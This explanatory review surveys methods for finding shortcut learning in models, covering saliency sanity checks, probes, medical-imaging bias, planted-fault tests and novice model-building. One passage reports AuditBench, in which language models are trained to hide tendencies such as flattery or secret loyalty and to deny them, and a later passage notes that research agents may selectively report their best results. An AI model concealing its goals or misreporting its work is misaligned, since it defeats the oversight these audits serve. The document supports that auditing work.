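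To find the reason, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, a version of LRP that explains why a model treats two pictures as similar. It attributes the similarity to pairs of regions, one from each picture. For two COVID-positive X-rays, the similarity came from written annotations on both. The researchers didn't need the COVID classifier or a record of where each X-ray came from to get this explanation.

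General-purpose models had similar faults, but not all had the same one. CLIP treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because both had a text logo in the corner, whereas SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching altered copies of the same picture, compared the trucks themselves. Adding a logo to every truck picture lowered CLIP's accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5% but barely changed the accuracy of the other two. Removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to text restored CLIP's accuracy to 85.0%.

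In pictures of fish, SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded to the people. Barlow Twins' accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% on a rebalanced test set in which every picture contained a person. A network trained with labels lost only 2 percentage points, so the new test set may have been slightly harder, but this explains little of Barlow Twins' loss.

Kauffmann and colleagues also studied a detector of manufacturing defects that compares each product picture with pictures of sound products. Its F1 was 0.92 across five kinds of product, but heatmaps showed that part of this score came from very fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths out such detail, F1 fell to 0.80 and the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring every picture before detection raised F1 to 0.93 under the new method.

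### Maps that barely depend on the model

A convincing heatmap that highlights the bird may do so regardless of what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests for this problem.

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a useful saliency map should change. Maps made from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which scores regions using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, produced almost the same map however many layers were random.

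In the second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess on new pictures, but its guided-backpropagation maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

With random weights, the positive and negative scores from integrated gradients and gradient times input no longer matched those of the trained network, but the outline of the bird was still visible. Multiplying by the input explains much of why the outline remained. If the background of a handwritten digit has the value zero, gradient times input is zero everywhere outside the digit, whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures much like some of these maps.

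LRP has the same weakness. In some networks, a common version of it is mathematically equivalent to gradient times input. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that LRP still showed the structure of a bird when several blocks of a network had random weights. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed their finding about the horse classifier by cutting out and pasting in the tag, so this weakness does not undermine it. Without those edits, the heatmap would have been weak evidence.

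The choice of task may also affect these tests. If a picture contains only one object, for instance, two very different models may both produce maps that highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used tasks designed to remove such confounding factors, and found that guided and plain backpropagation did equally well on them.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Even a map that depends on the model may not alert a developer who doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this by planting a shortcut (a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background) in the training pictures of one class. The tasks were estimating age from hand X-rays, grading knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds.

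They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to pictures of other classes switched its prediction to the planted class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time. They then compared maps using a visual similarity measure that is 1 for identical pictures and below 0.005 for unrelated ones. The table shows the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays.

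| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged X-ray, and a map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model's map of a tagged X-ray, and a map that marks only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound models' maps of an untagged X-ray | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

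SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the picture. The first row shows that the maps marked the tag when a faulty model used it, but the second shows that they also partly marked it when a sound model did not use it, which could cause a false alarm. For dog breeds, the gradient's score was higher for the sound model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). None of the methods reliably revealed a blurred background.

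The third row simulates a developer who has only pictures without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the problem to this developer. The evidence is clearest for guided backpropagation, whose maps were much the same for both models. By the researchers' own scale, the other three figures indicate only weak similarity, so those maps did change. But a developer would not normally have a sound model to compare them with, and no map can mark a tag that is not in the picture.

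The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, the faulty model's median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so none of the explanations led people to clearly reject it. With a warning, only TCAV did, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user names.

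*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different measure and concluded, more favourably, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. The horse classifier is a real example, since nobody had suspected that it relied on the tag. But the tag was visible, in a fixed place and present in many of the pictures the researchers inspected. A background blur covers a large area and has no distinct shape, so a person looking at a heatmap could easily miss it.

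### Information a model holds and information it uses

To build a probe, the developer freezes the model, runs many cases through it, records the activations at one layer, and trains a small classifier to predict an attribute from them, such as each patient's sex. If the probe predicts sex accurately on new cases, that layer holds information about it.

A probe can detect information in a model's activations that the model does not use. Suppose two models compute the same two activations in a layer, h₁ for signs of disease and h₂ for sex. One model outputs 2h₁ and the other outputs 2h₁ + h₂. A probe predicts sex equally well from either model's activations, but only the second model's output depends on h₂.

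Concept activation vectors, on which TCAV is based, address this difference. The developer trains a linear probe to separate cases with and without a concept, and takes the direction v in which its score rises fastest. The model's sensitivity to the concept is then

S = ∇f(h) · v,

where ∇f(h) is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. In the example v is (0, 1), so S is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that the cases should usually all come from one class. Otherwise, because the shortcut and the core feature occur together, v will point partly towards the core feature.

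**Race in medical images.** Radiologists generally assume that they cannot tell a patient's race from a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On data from other sources, the AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

The researchers tried to explain this with known differences between the patient groups. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, diagnoses and body build reached 0.65, far below the 0.95 or more that networks achieved with the images.

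They also could not find the information in any one part of the image. In most cases, the networks performed almost as well with only a ninth of the X-ray. Covering the regions marked by attribution maps lowered the AUC, but not below 0.67. The networks also did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels, and they still performed well after a filter removed all recognisable anatomy.

This result may not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound, but not race. Their limited success with race seemed to come from predicting known confounders.

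Gichoya and colleagues showed that the images contain information about race by training networks to recognise it. Their result does not establish whether a network trained to recognise disease also encodes race or, even if it does, whether it treats patients unfairly.

**Encoding and unfair errors.** In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied both the encoding of demographic attributes and unfair errors. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to detect three conditions or to recognise X-rays with no abnormal finding. They then trained probes on the frozen features to predict age, race, sex, and the combination of race and sex. The features of ordinarily trained models contained substantial information about all of these attributes.

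The researchers measured unfairness by how much more often a model missed illness in one group than in another. The gap between age groups reached 30 points. Gaps tended to be larger in models from which a probe could predict an attribute more accurately, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five cases the paper highlights.

Yang and colleagues note that a model may encode an attribute without using it, so a high probe score alone doesn't show that the model is unfair. The correlation between encoding and fairness gaps doesn't prove that encoding causes the gaps, because the training settings may affect both. Better evidence comes from DANN, a training method that tries to remove the attribute from the features. It had the smallest average gaps of the six methods compared when tested on X-rays from other hospitals.

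The probe was also useful for choosing a model. A small gap on the Boston data did not guarantee a small gap elsewhere, and in five of 16 combinations of task and attribute, the two gaps were negatively correlated. Across 42 tests on outside data, the models whose features revealed least about the attribute had smaller gaps on average than the models that looked fairest in Boston. The paper gives p-values as low as 10⁻⁹⁴ for this comparison, but 42 tests alone could not produce a value that low. It seems to reflect the 1,000 resamples that the researchers drew from those tests, and so overstates the certainty of the result.

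Removing an attribute is not always right. Sex directly affects breast-cancer risk, for example, so a model that ignored it would be worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model's reliance on an attribute should match the attribute's true causal effect.

### Tests with planted faults

Researchers can measure how well these methods work only if they know the right answer, so in recent studies they have planted faults in models and then tried to find or correct them.

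**Sounds.** Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, describe a method that turns explanations into words.

1. Divide a recording into pieces of a tenth of a second, silence random combinations of them, and record how the classifier's output changes. A second model uses these results to estimate how much each piece matters.
2. Silence everything except the most important 10%, and ask six audio-language models to describe what is left.
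3. Have a language model condense the descriptions of 30 recordings per class into five concepts, and keep those on which at least three of the six models agree.

They tested it on sounds that often occur together, such as applause and laughter. For each of five pairs, they trained one classifier on recordings with the accompanying sound and one on recordings without it. A classifier had learned the shortcut if it did significantly worse when the test recordings lacked the accompanying sound. The table shows the average of each classifier's accuracy on the target class and its accuracy on all other recordings.

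| Target and accompanying sound | Sound present in test | Sound absent | Concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | "Laughter" |
| Car and male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | "Male speech" |
| Liquid and female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | "Speaking" |
| Bird and wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | Only "continuous sound" |
| Dog and clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None related to a clock |

Four classifiers had learned the shortcut, and the method identified it in three of them. It raised no false alarm about an accompanying sound for the dog classifier or the five classifiers trained without such sounds, but six cases are too few to show that false alarms are rare.

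For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the method also listed the unexpected concepts "beep" and "explosion". Bolaños and colleagues attribute the first to music that the silencing had cut off, and the second to language models that misidentified the applause. A developer who didn't know the right answer would have to investigate both.

**Finding and correcting shortcuts in images.** Delzer and Bender compared five ways to correct an image classifier that relies on a shortcut, when data are scarce and the shortcut almost always gives the right answer, even in the validation set. Two of the methods were group DRO and last-layer retraining, and the other three came from research on explanations.

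One of these uses a concept vector v of length 1 to remove the shortcut from the activations h:

h_new = h − (v · h)v + (v · z)v,

where z is the average activation of cases without the shortcut. With h = (3, 5), z = (2, 1) and v = (0, 1), the result is (3, 1). The second number now has its usual value and the first is unchanged. But if the shortcut's direction were (0.6, 0.8), the first number would also fall, from 3 to 0.72, and the model could lose part of the core feature. This is the difficulty that Le and colleagues met in the skin-lesion network, where single units responded to both the lesion and the patch.

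Another method penalises the model for being sensitive to v. The last, counterfactual knowledge distillation, alters pictures just enough to change the model's decision and adds them to the training data to break the spurious correlation.

Explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. Bender also led the 2023 paper that introduced that method, so the comparison is not fully independent. Group DRO may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers applied it to models that were already faulty instead of using it from the start of training.

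All the methods except counterfactual knowledge distillation need group labels, so Delzer and Bender ran those methods once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and with very small groups, which are common in practice. The validation sets also contained too few cases from the rare groups to choose settings reliably.

**Hidden behaviours in language models.** A language model's fault may be a tendency that most conversations never reveal. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 such tendencies, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They then trained the models not to admit to these tendencies.

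The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with each model and use one additional tool, and it then made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows the success rates with some of the tools.

| Tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Sends ordinary messages and instructions | 35.5% |
| Text completion, many prompts | Has the model continue plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
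| User sampling, many prompts | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, many prompts | Supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Shifts the activations in a direction associated with honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts. Without it, they did no better than chatting. Marks and colleagues had already used text completion and user sampling in a 2025 audit.

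Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with models that had learned their tendency from documents about it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. With these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can interpret, gave little benefit on any type of model. Some tools produced useful evidence, but the investigator used them too rarely, could not separate the evidence from noise, or did not turn it into a correct guess.

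These success rates do not measure false alarms. An audit could succeed even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong, but a real developer would have to check all ten.

### What access each method needs

Some of these methods work on models available only as an online service, while others require a copy of the model's weights.

| Method | Access to the model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient maps, LRP and BiLRP | Weights and activations | Pictures that contain the shortcut |
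| SpRAy | The same | Enough such pictures to form a cluster, and a person to judge the clusters |
| Probes and concept vectors | Activations, and gradients to measure sensitivity | Cases labelled for the attribute or concept |
| Audio pipeline | Outputs only | Several audio-language models |
| Chat-based audit | Ordinary conversation | An investigator and many prompts |
| Text completion, user sampling and prefilling | Control over the exact text the model continues | A helper model to write prompts |
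| Activation tools in AuditBench | Weights and activations | An investigator able to interpret the results |

A hospital that can only send X-rays to a vendor's server could cover parts of an image and record how the output changes, but it could not train a probe on the vendor's model. It would have to ask the vendor to train one and report how strongly the model's features encode race, age and sex.

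## Why novices miss these faults and how far experts do better

A developer who trusts a high score has no reason to run further tests. Researchers often describe this as a typical mistake of novices, meaning people who build or judge a model without formal training in machine learning. No study seems to have tested this directly by giving novices and experts the same model with a planted shortcut and counting how many in each group find it. The evidence comes from interviews, small studies of either novices or experts, and a few comparisons that measured something else, such as trust.

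### How people without training build models

Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*, studied people who were building models for their own purposes and had no degree in machine learning, statistics, mathematics or artificial intelligence. They interviewed 14 of these non-experts, including software engineers, a botanist and an artist, and surveyed another 98. They also interviewed 10 consultants, trained data scientists whom some of the non-experts had hired.

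Almost all the non-experts treated percentage accuracy as the only measure of success. Some put a model into use as soon as its accuracy looked good, unaware that it might be biased or overfitted (fitted so closely to the training examples that it does worse on new ones). None of them mentioned overfitting or considered how the model would do on new data.

When a model performed badly, most of the novices had only one remedy, adding more data. None had ever removed or simplified an input. More data from the same source usually contains the same spurious correlations, so adding it would leave a shortcut in place.

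The consultants, by contrast, said they started with a simple model and changed one component at a time, so that they knew which change had caused a problem. Almost all built in checkpoints, such as a limit on missing values that the data had to meet before training. They reviewed each step with subject experts and monitored the model for weeks after deployment.

This contrast rests on what people said about their own work. The survey's main question asked respondents to describe a recent project, so someone who understood overfitting might not have mentioned it. Nobody checked whether the consultants' models had fewer faults. Some of the non-experts had little need for a model that generalises. One wanted only to detect sounds in his own home, such as the ding of a microwave, and his model worked only there.

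Others wanted insight into their data more than predictions. The manager of a mortgage website, for example, hoped to learn why people abandoned their applications halfway. A shortcut could do more harm there than in a sound detector, because the user would mistake the spurious feature for a real finding.

In *"What are they not telling me?" Learning machine learning*, Cinca, Costanza and colleagues (2025) followed 20 novices as they built their first models. All were unpaid volunteers. Nine had doctorates, and many had some background in statistics or data analysis. A two-hour tutorial introduced them to test sets, cross-validation and the confusion matrix, a table showing which classes a model mistakes for which. They then built a model to recognise shapes such as triangles and circles, and explained in an interview how they would predict the length of bike-sharing trips.

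Fifteen of the 20 described a sound procedure, including holding back a test set and deciding which inputs to avoid. Several brought up bias, and one pointed out that other variables can be connected to race even if race is not an input to the model. But when they chose among their own models, they took the one with the highest accuracy. They had little reason to do otherwise, since the tutorial question was which algorithm had performed best and nothing serious depended on the answer.

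Some participants also wanted to exclude outliers that lowered a model's performance. This is risky because, if a dataset contains a shortcut, the outliers may be the only cases that contradict it. Deleting them would then remove the evidence against the shortcut from both the training and the test set.

### A score of over 95% from a useless model

Cohoon and Furman (2025), in *Machine Learning Experiences*, describe how their group of software testers at IBM taught themselves machine learning and tried to predict which program repairs would introduce new errors. Their first model was more than 95% accurate on the test data, and they were "ecstatic". It turned out that the model labelled every repair a "good fix", which was usually correct because bad fixes were rare.

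The testers discovered this when they saw that precision and recall were poor. A developer can find the fault with these metrics only by calculating them for the rare class. Suppose 95 of 100 fixes are good. For the class "good fix", the useless model has a precision of 95% and a recall of 100%. For "bad fix", its recall is zero. Cohoon and Furman switch between the two classes in their explanation. They count a correctly identified bad fix as a true positive, but then define recall as the share of good fixes that the model identifies. A beginner who followed the second definition could get high precision and recall from the useless model.

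Even with the right class, the team disagreed about how to interpret the results. In one set of results, a model caught 7 of 30 bad fixes and was right in 7 of the 8 cases it flagged. One member was pleased with the 88% precision, and another was disappointed by the 23% recall.

Managers can misread a model's score even when the person who built it does not. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning in the public sector. One of them, at a regional police department, was building a model to predict car accidents from 40 million records, very few of which involved a crash. Senior managers saw an apparent accuracy of 100%, but the precision was only 20%. The modeller knew this and had found that managers understood statements such as "a 1/5 chance of an accident here tomorrow".

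### Judging a system by its visible errors

Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, tested whether laypeople notice a spurious correlation when they can see the training data. In three online experiments, they showed a total of 769 participants a prototype that was supposed to recognise emotions from faces, and pictures from its training data. In one version, the happy faces were white and the sad faces were Black. In another, all the faces were white.

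Participants then judged whether the system treated every racial group equally. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that most noticed no bias. They began to notice it when they saw the system misread Black people's emotions while doing well on white people's. They then based their judgments on the errors and ignored the training pictures. In the third experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants, Black participants were more likely to see a problem, mainly when the unhappy faces were all Black.

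The question about equal treatment does not distinguish people who overlooked the pattern from those who saw it but did not expect it to affect the system. An expert who knows that models exploit such patterns might do better, but the experiments had no comparison group of experts to test this.

People who judge a model by its errors will miss a bias that causes none in testing. If the happy faces in the training and test data are all white and the sad faces are all Black, a model can classify emotion by race and make no errors on the test. The errors may not appear until people rely on the model and use it on a happy Black person or a sad white one.

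Seeing a few errors may not reveal the fault either. Suppose a model is wrong on 60% of cases from a group that makes up 5% of all cases, and right on the rest, for an overall error rate of 3%. Someone who looks at 20 random answers has a 54% chance of seeing no errors and an 88% chance of seeing at most one, which is too few to show that the errors are concentrated in one group.

### Four possible causes

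These mistakes could have several causes, each needing a different remedy. One possible cause is what the tool displays. A tool that reports a single percentage encourages its users to judge by it. The IBM testers are the best evidence for this, because they found the fault once they looked at precision and recall. But displaying more is not always enough. Cinca and colleagues' participants had a confusion matrix and still went by accuracy, and many complained that it did not explain why the model was wrong or how to improve it. Chen and colleagues' participants made their mistakes even though they had the training pictures.

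Another possible cause is that novices have no concept of unseen data. Some participants in Yang and colleagues' interviews said they struggled to grasp it. The concept seems easy to teach, however. In Cinca and colleagues' tutorial, all 19 people who answered the question about why a test set is useful got it right.

The IBM testers held back part of their data and still misread the score, so knowing about test sets is not enough to prevent this mistake. Nor does it expose a shortcut that works equally well in the test set. To find one, a developer needs to understand that future cases may differ from all the data collected so far, which is a harder idea. Leakage in published research shows that people with formal training do not always apply it.

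Novices may also not know how hard the task should be. An experienced developer might have been suspicious when a first attempt predicted faulty repairs with over 95% accuracy. The consultants in Yang and colleagues' study estimated the difficulty beforehand, for instance by asking whether a person could tell the classes apart. The non-experts usually decided what they wanted and started on a model without this step. The botanist planned to detect plants' health from video simply because biologists already used that kind of data.

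One of Cinca and colleagues' participants suggested that 80% accuracy is good for any task, although 11 others said that the threshold might depend on the context. This evidence is mostly anecdotal. Experts can also misjudge accuracy scores. Researchers went on reporting accuracies above 99% on the ISOT fake-news corpus, where a model can succeed just by recognising the publisher.

Finally, novices may miss faults because they trust a model more when they have helped build it. All the non-experts whom Yang and colleagues interviewed were confident that their models were valid, and they trusted the results more than their consultants did. The consultants believed that clients trusted a model more if they had helped build it, so they showed clients every version and kept the algorithms explainable, even when this lowered performance.

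This is the consultants' opinion, and Yang and colleagues recommend testing it. It may instead be that people who already trust machine learning get more involved. One of Cinca and colleagues' participants did say that following a systematic process had increased his confidence in the model. But people, including professionals, can trust a faulty model just as readily when they had no part in building it.

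### How well data scientists do

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant had one of two common explanation tools, which chart how much each input contributes to the predictions. The researchers had built six problems into the exercise, based on interviews about what goes wrong in practice.

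| Problem | How it appeared | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | For 10% of the high earners, the age was replaced by 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Outdated data | The data came from 1994 | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" counted as different | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Two inputs recorded the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
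| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours were grouped into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Participants had to improve the model using 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |

On average, people noticed about two and a half of the six problems. The test was lenient, because every problem had a question that pointed towards it, and any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing.

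The first problem is the closest to a shortcut. Being 38 predicted a high income only because of how missing values in the data had been filled in, and the charts showed a spike at that age. One participant commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Seven of the 11 participants missed the problem. With so few participants, the true share of data scientists who would catch it could be from about 11% to 69%.

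Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. For about half of them, they rearranged the names in the charts so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were no less willing to put it into use. Across both versions, about two thirds considered it ready. Some trusted the explanation tools because these were popular and publicly available, and few could describe correctly what the charts showed. (Even someone who reads such charts correctly may miss a shortcut, because explanation methods have technical limits of their own.)

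The survey also provides the closest thing to a comparison of novices and experts. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, which was the better judgement. But Kaur and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the effect was modest. Experience accounts for only about 7% of the variation in confidence in the model, based on a correlation of −0.27 that they call strong. One participant with two months of experience was worried by the spike in age, while another with four years saw no red flags even though the names were in the wrong places.

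In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca (2026) compared novices' and experts' opinions of the explanations given by a no-code platform, using a sample of 20 users. The novices found the explanations useful, accurate and trustworthy, while the experts were more critical of their completeness and trusted the system less. More critical users may be more likely to look for a fault, but nobody in this study had to find one.

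Two randomised experiments suggest that factors other than expertise also matter. In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had about 400 AI engineers each develop an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics. They varied the training data, the incentives, and how much the engineers knew about AI ethics. Biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. Engineers with better data also worked harder, which accounted for a third of the benefit of better data. Engineers evidently do not reliably correct for bad data, though the experiment had no novices to compare them with.

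In the other experiment, the dog-breed study, Adebayo and colleagues warned randomly chosen participants about spurious signals. Only the warned participants clearly rejected the faulty model, and they did so with only one kind of explanation. Suspecting a specific fault may therefore help people reject a faulty model.

### What novices know about the subject

Many novices know more about the data than the experts do. Most of the non-experts Yang and colleagues studied were specialists in their model's subject. Even those who worked with consultants took the lead in interpreting the data, suggesting important inputs and preventing senseless changes. A software tester may know that only one team fills in a particular field, and a nurse may know that a test is done only on patients who are already very ill. A data scientist who sees only the column names could mistake either for a useful input.

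*Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) gives an example where knowledge of radiography is needed. In a set of chest X-rays, its method revealed that patients labelled as having COVID-19 appeared closer to the scanner. A radiographer could probably recognise that as a difference in how staff positioned the patients.

This advantage helps only if novices find out which inputs their model relies on. Yang and colleagues report that the non-experts they studied did not try to inspect their models or even chart their data. The IBM testers did both. They listed the inputs with the most influence on the model and asked whether these matched what specialists expected.

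Subject knowledge has limits too. Radiologists would not think to check for signs of race in an X-ray, because they cannot see any. People can also reject a sound model because it contradicts their beliefs. A tax official told Veale and colleagues that clients tended to lose faith in a model that left out their favourite risk indicators, however well it performed.

### No-code tools and AI agents

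No-code tools let people build a model by connecting boxes on a screen or answering questions. Researchers have mostly studied whether such tools make the work easier. In a typical 2025 study, *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management*, 15 people built image and text classifiers, either by writing code or by instructing a language model. The study measured how many tasks they completed, how fast they worked, how many syntax errors they made and how complex they found the task. Participants could do well on all four measures and still build a model that relies on a shortcut.

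*AutoML in Cybersecurity* (2025) warns that people who use automated tools without understanding them can quickly produce a biased model. The warning is plausible, but the study compared the tools and did not observe people using them.

Some newer tools try to prevent mistakes by changing what the user sees. *EasyClassifier* (2026) presents a program for researchers who cannot code, on the grounds that most errors occur in evaluation. The program asks one question at a time, uses a sound evaluation procedure by default, and shows the user which number to report. This can prevent the common error of trying many classifiers and reporting the best score. If ten classifiers each have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent mistakes on 100 cases, the best will typically score about 86%.

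*4Cast Lab* (2026) describes an app that rates classifiers in words. The app rates a classifier as useful only if the classifier does significantly better than the base rate, has an AUC of at least 0.65 on the test set, and shows no strong sign of overfitting. A classifier that fails to beat the base rate gets the verdict "No usable model". The IBM testers would have seen that verdict for their first model instead of a score of over 95%.

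Such a verdict cannot reveal a shortcut that also works in the test set. The program that ranked chest X-rays only by hospital had an AUC of 0.861, well above the app's threshold.

*Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (Detjen, Finster and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guidance improves beginners' decisions. The 18 participants, most of them with technical training, first planned an experiment with any help they liked, including ChatGPT. They then revised the plan with a tool that ranks methods by published evidence. Their overall plans improved, but their scores on a quiz about specific choices did not improve significantly.

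Neither result is firm. Everyone used the tool second, so the better plans may be partly due to the extra half-hour. The study was also too small to rule out a moderate improvement on the quiz. Detjen and colleagues calculated that 16 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but the usual formula for a simple before-and-after comparison gives ((1.96 + 0.84)/0.3)² ≈ 87 people.

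AI agents do more than no-code tools, because they can write the code, run the experiments and report the results. An agent could run tests that a novice has never heard of. But it could also try hundreds of models and report the one that scored best by luck, and a novice would find it hard to tell which it had done.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for poor choice of benchmarks, leakage and selective reporting. In one test, which offered 20 benchmark datasets, the paper reports "first-4 selection rates" of about 80%. This suggests that a dataset's place in the list influenced the choice more than its suitability did. Developers have since replaced the models these systems used, so current agents may do better. There seems to be no study yet of whether novices working with an agent end up with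 fewer hidden faults than novices working alone.

### Test-driven machine teaching and checklists

Yang and colleagues proposed a remedy called test-driven machine teaching, based on the programming practice of writing tests before the program.

1. Before any training, the tool shows the data and asks the user to pick test cases that represent what the model should be able to do.
2. It warns the user if the selection is skewed, for example if it contains only positive cases.
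3. It recommends inputs and algorithms that suit the data and the chosen cases, and points out serious flaws in the data.
4. After training, it shows the model's prediction for every test case, so that the user does not rely on a percentage alone.
5. It suggests what to change next.

The idea suits novices, who Yang and colleagues found already understand a model as something that turns inputs into outputs. It also uses their knowledge of the subject. Someone who knows birds, for example, might deliberately pick a duck on a lawn.

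However, the tool would also guide users towards a statistically representative selection, which could make shortcuts harder to find. Only 1.2% of the training pictures in Waterbirds show a waterbird on land, so a representative selection of 40 pictures has about a 38% chance of including at least one. To expose a shortcut, the user needs more rare cases than a representative selection contains. If the data contain none, as with the cats photographed only by day, the user cannot pick any. Yang and colleagues presented the method as a design concept and left its evaluation to future research.

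Cinca and colleagues suggest a simpler aid, a checklist for novices to follow while they build a model. They cite 2006 research that found checklists reduce errors caused by the limits of human memory. They did not test a checklist, and forgetting is only part of the problem. A checklist can remind a developer to compare the score with a trivial baseline, and that reminder would have been enough for the IBM testers. An item such as "check the results for each group" is harder to follow, because the developer still has to work out which groups to check.
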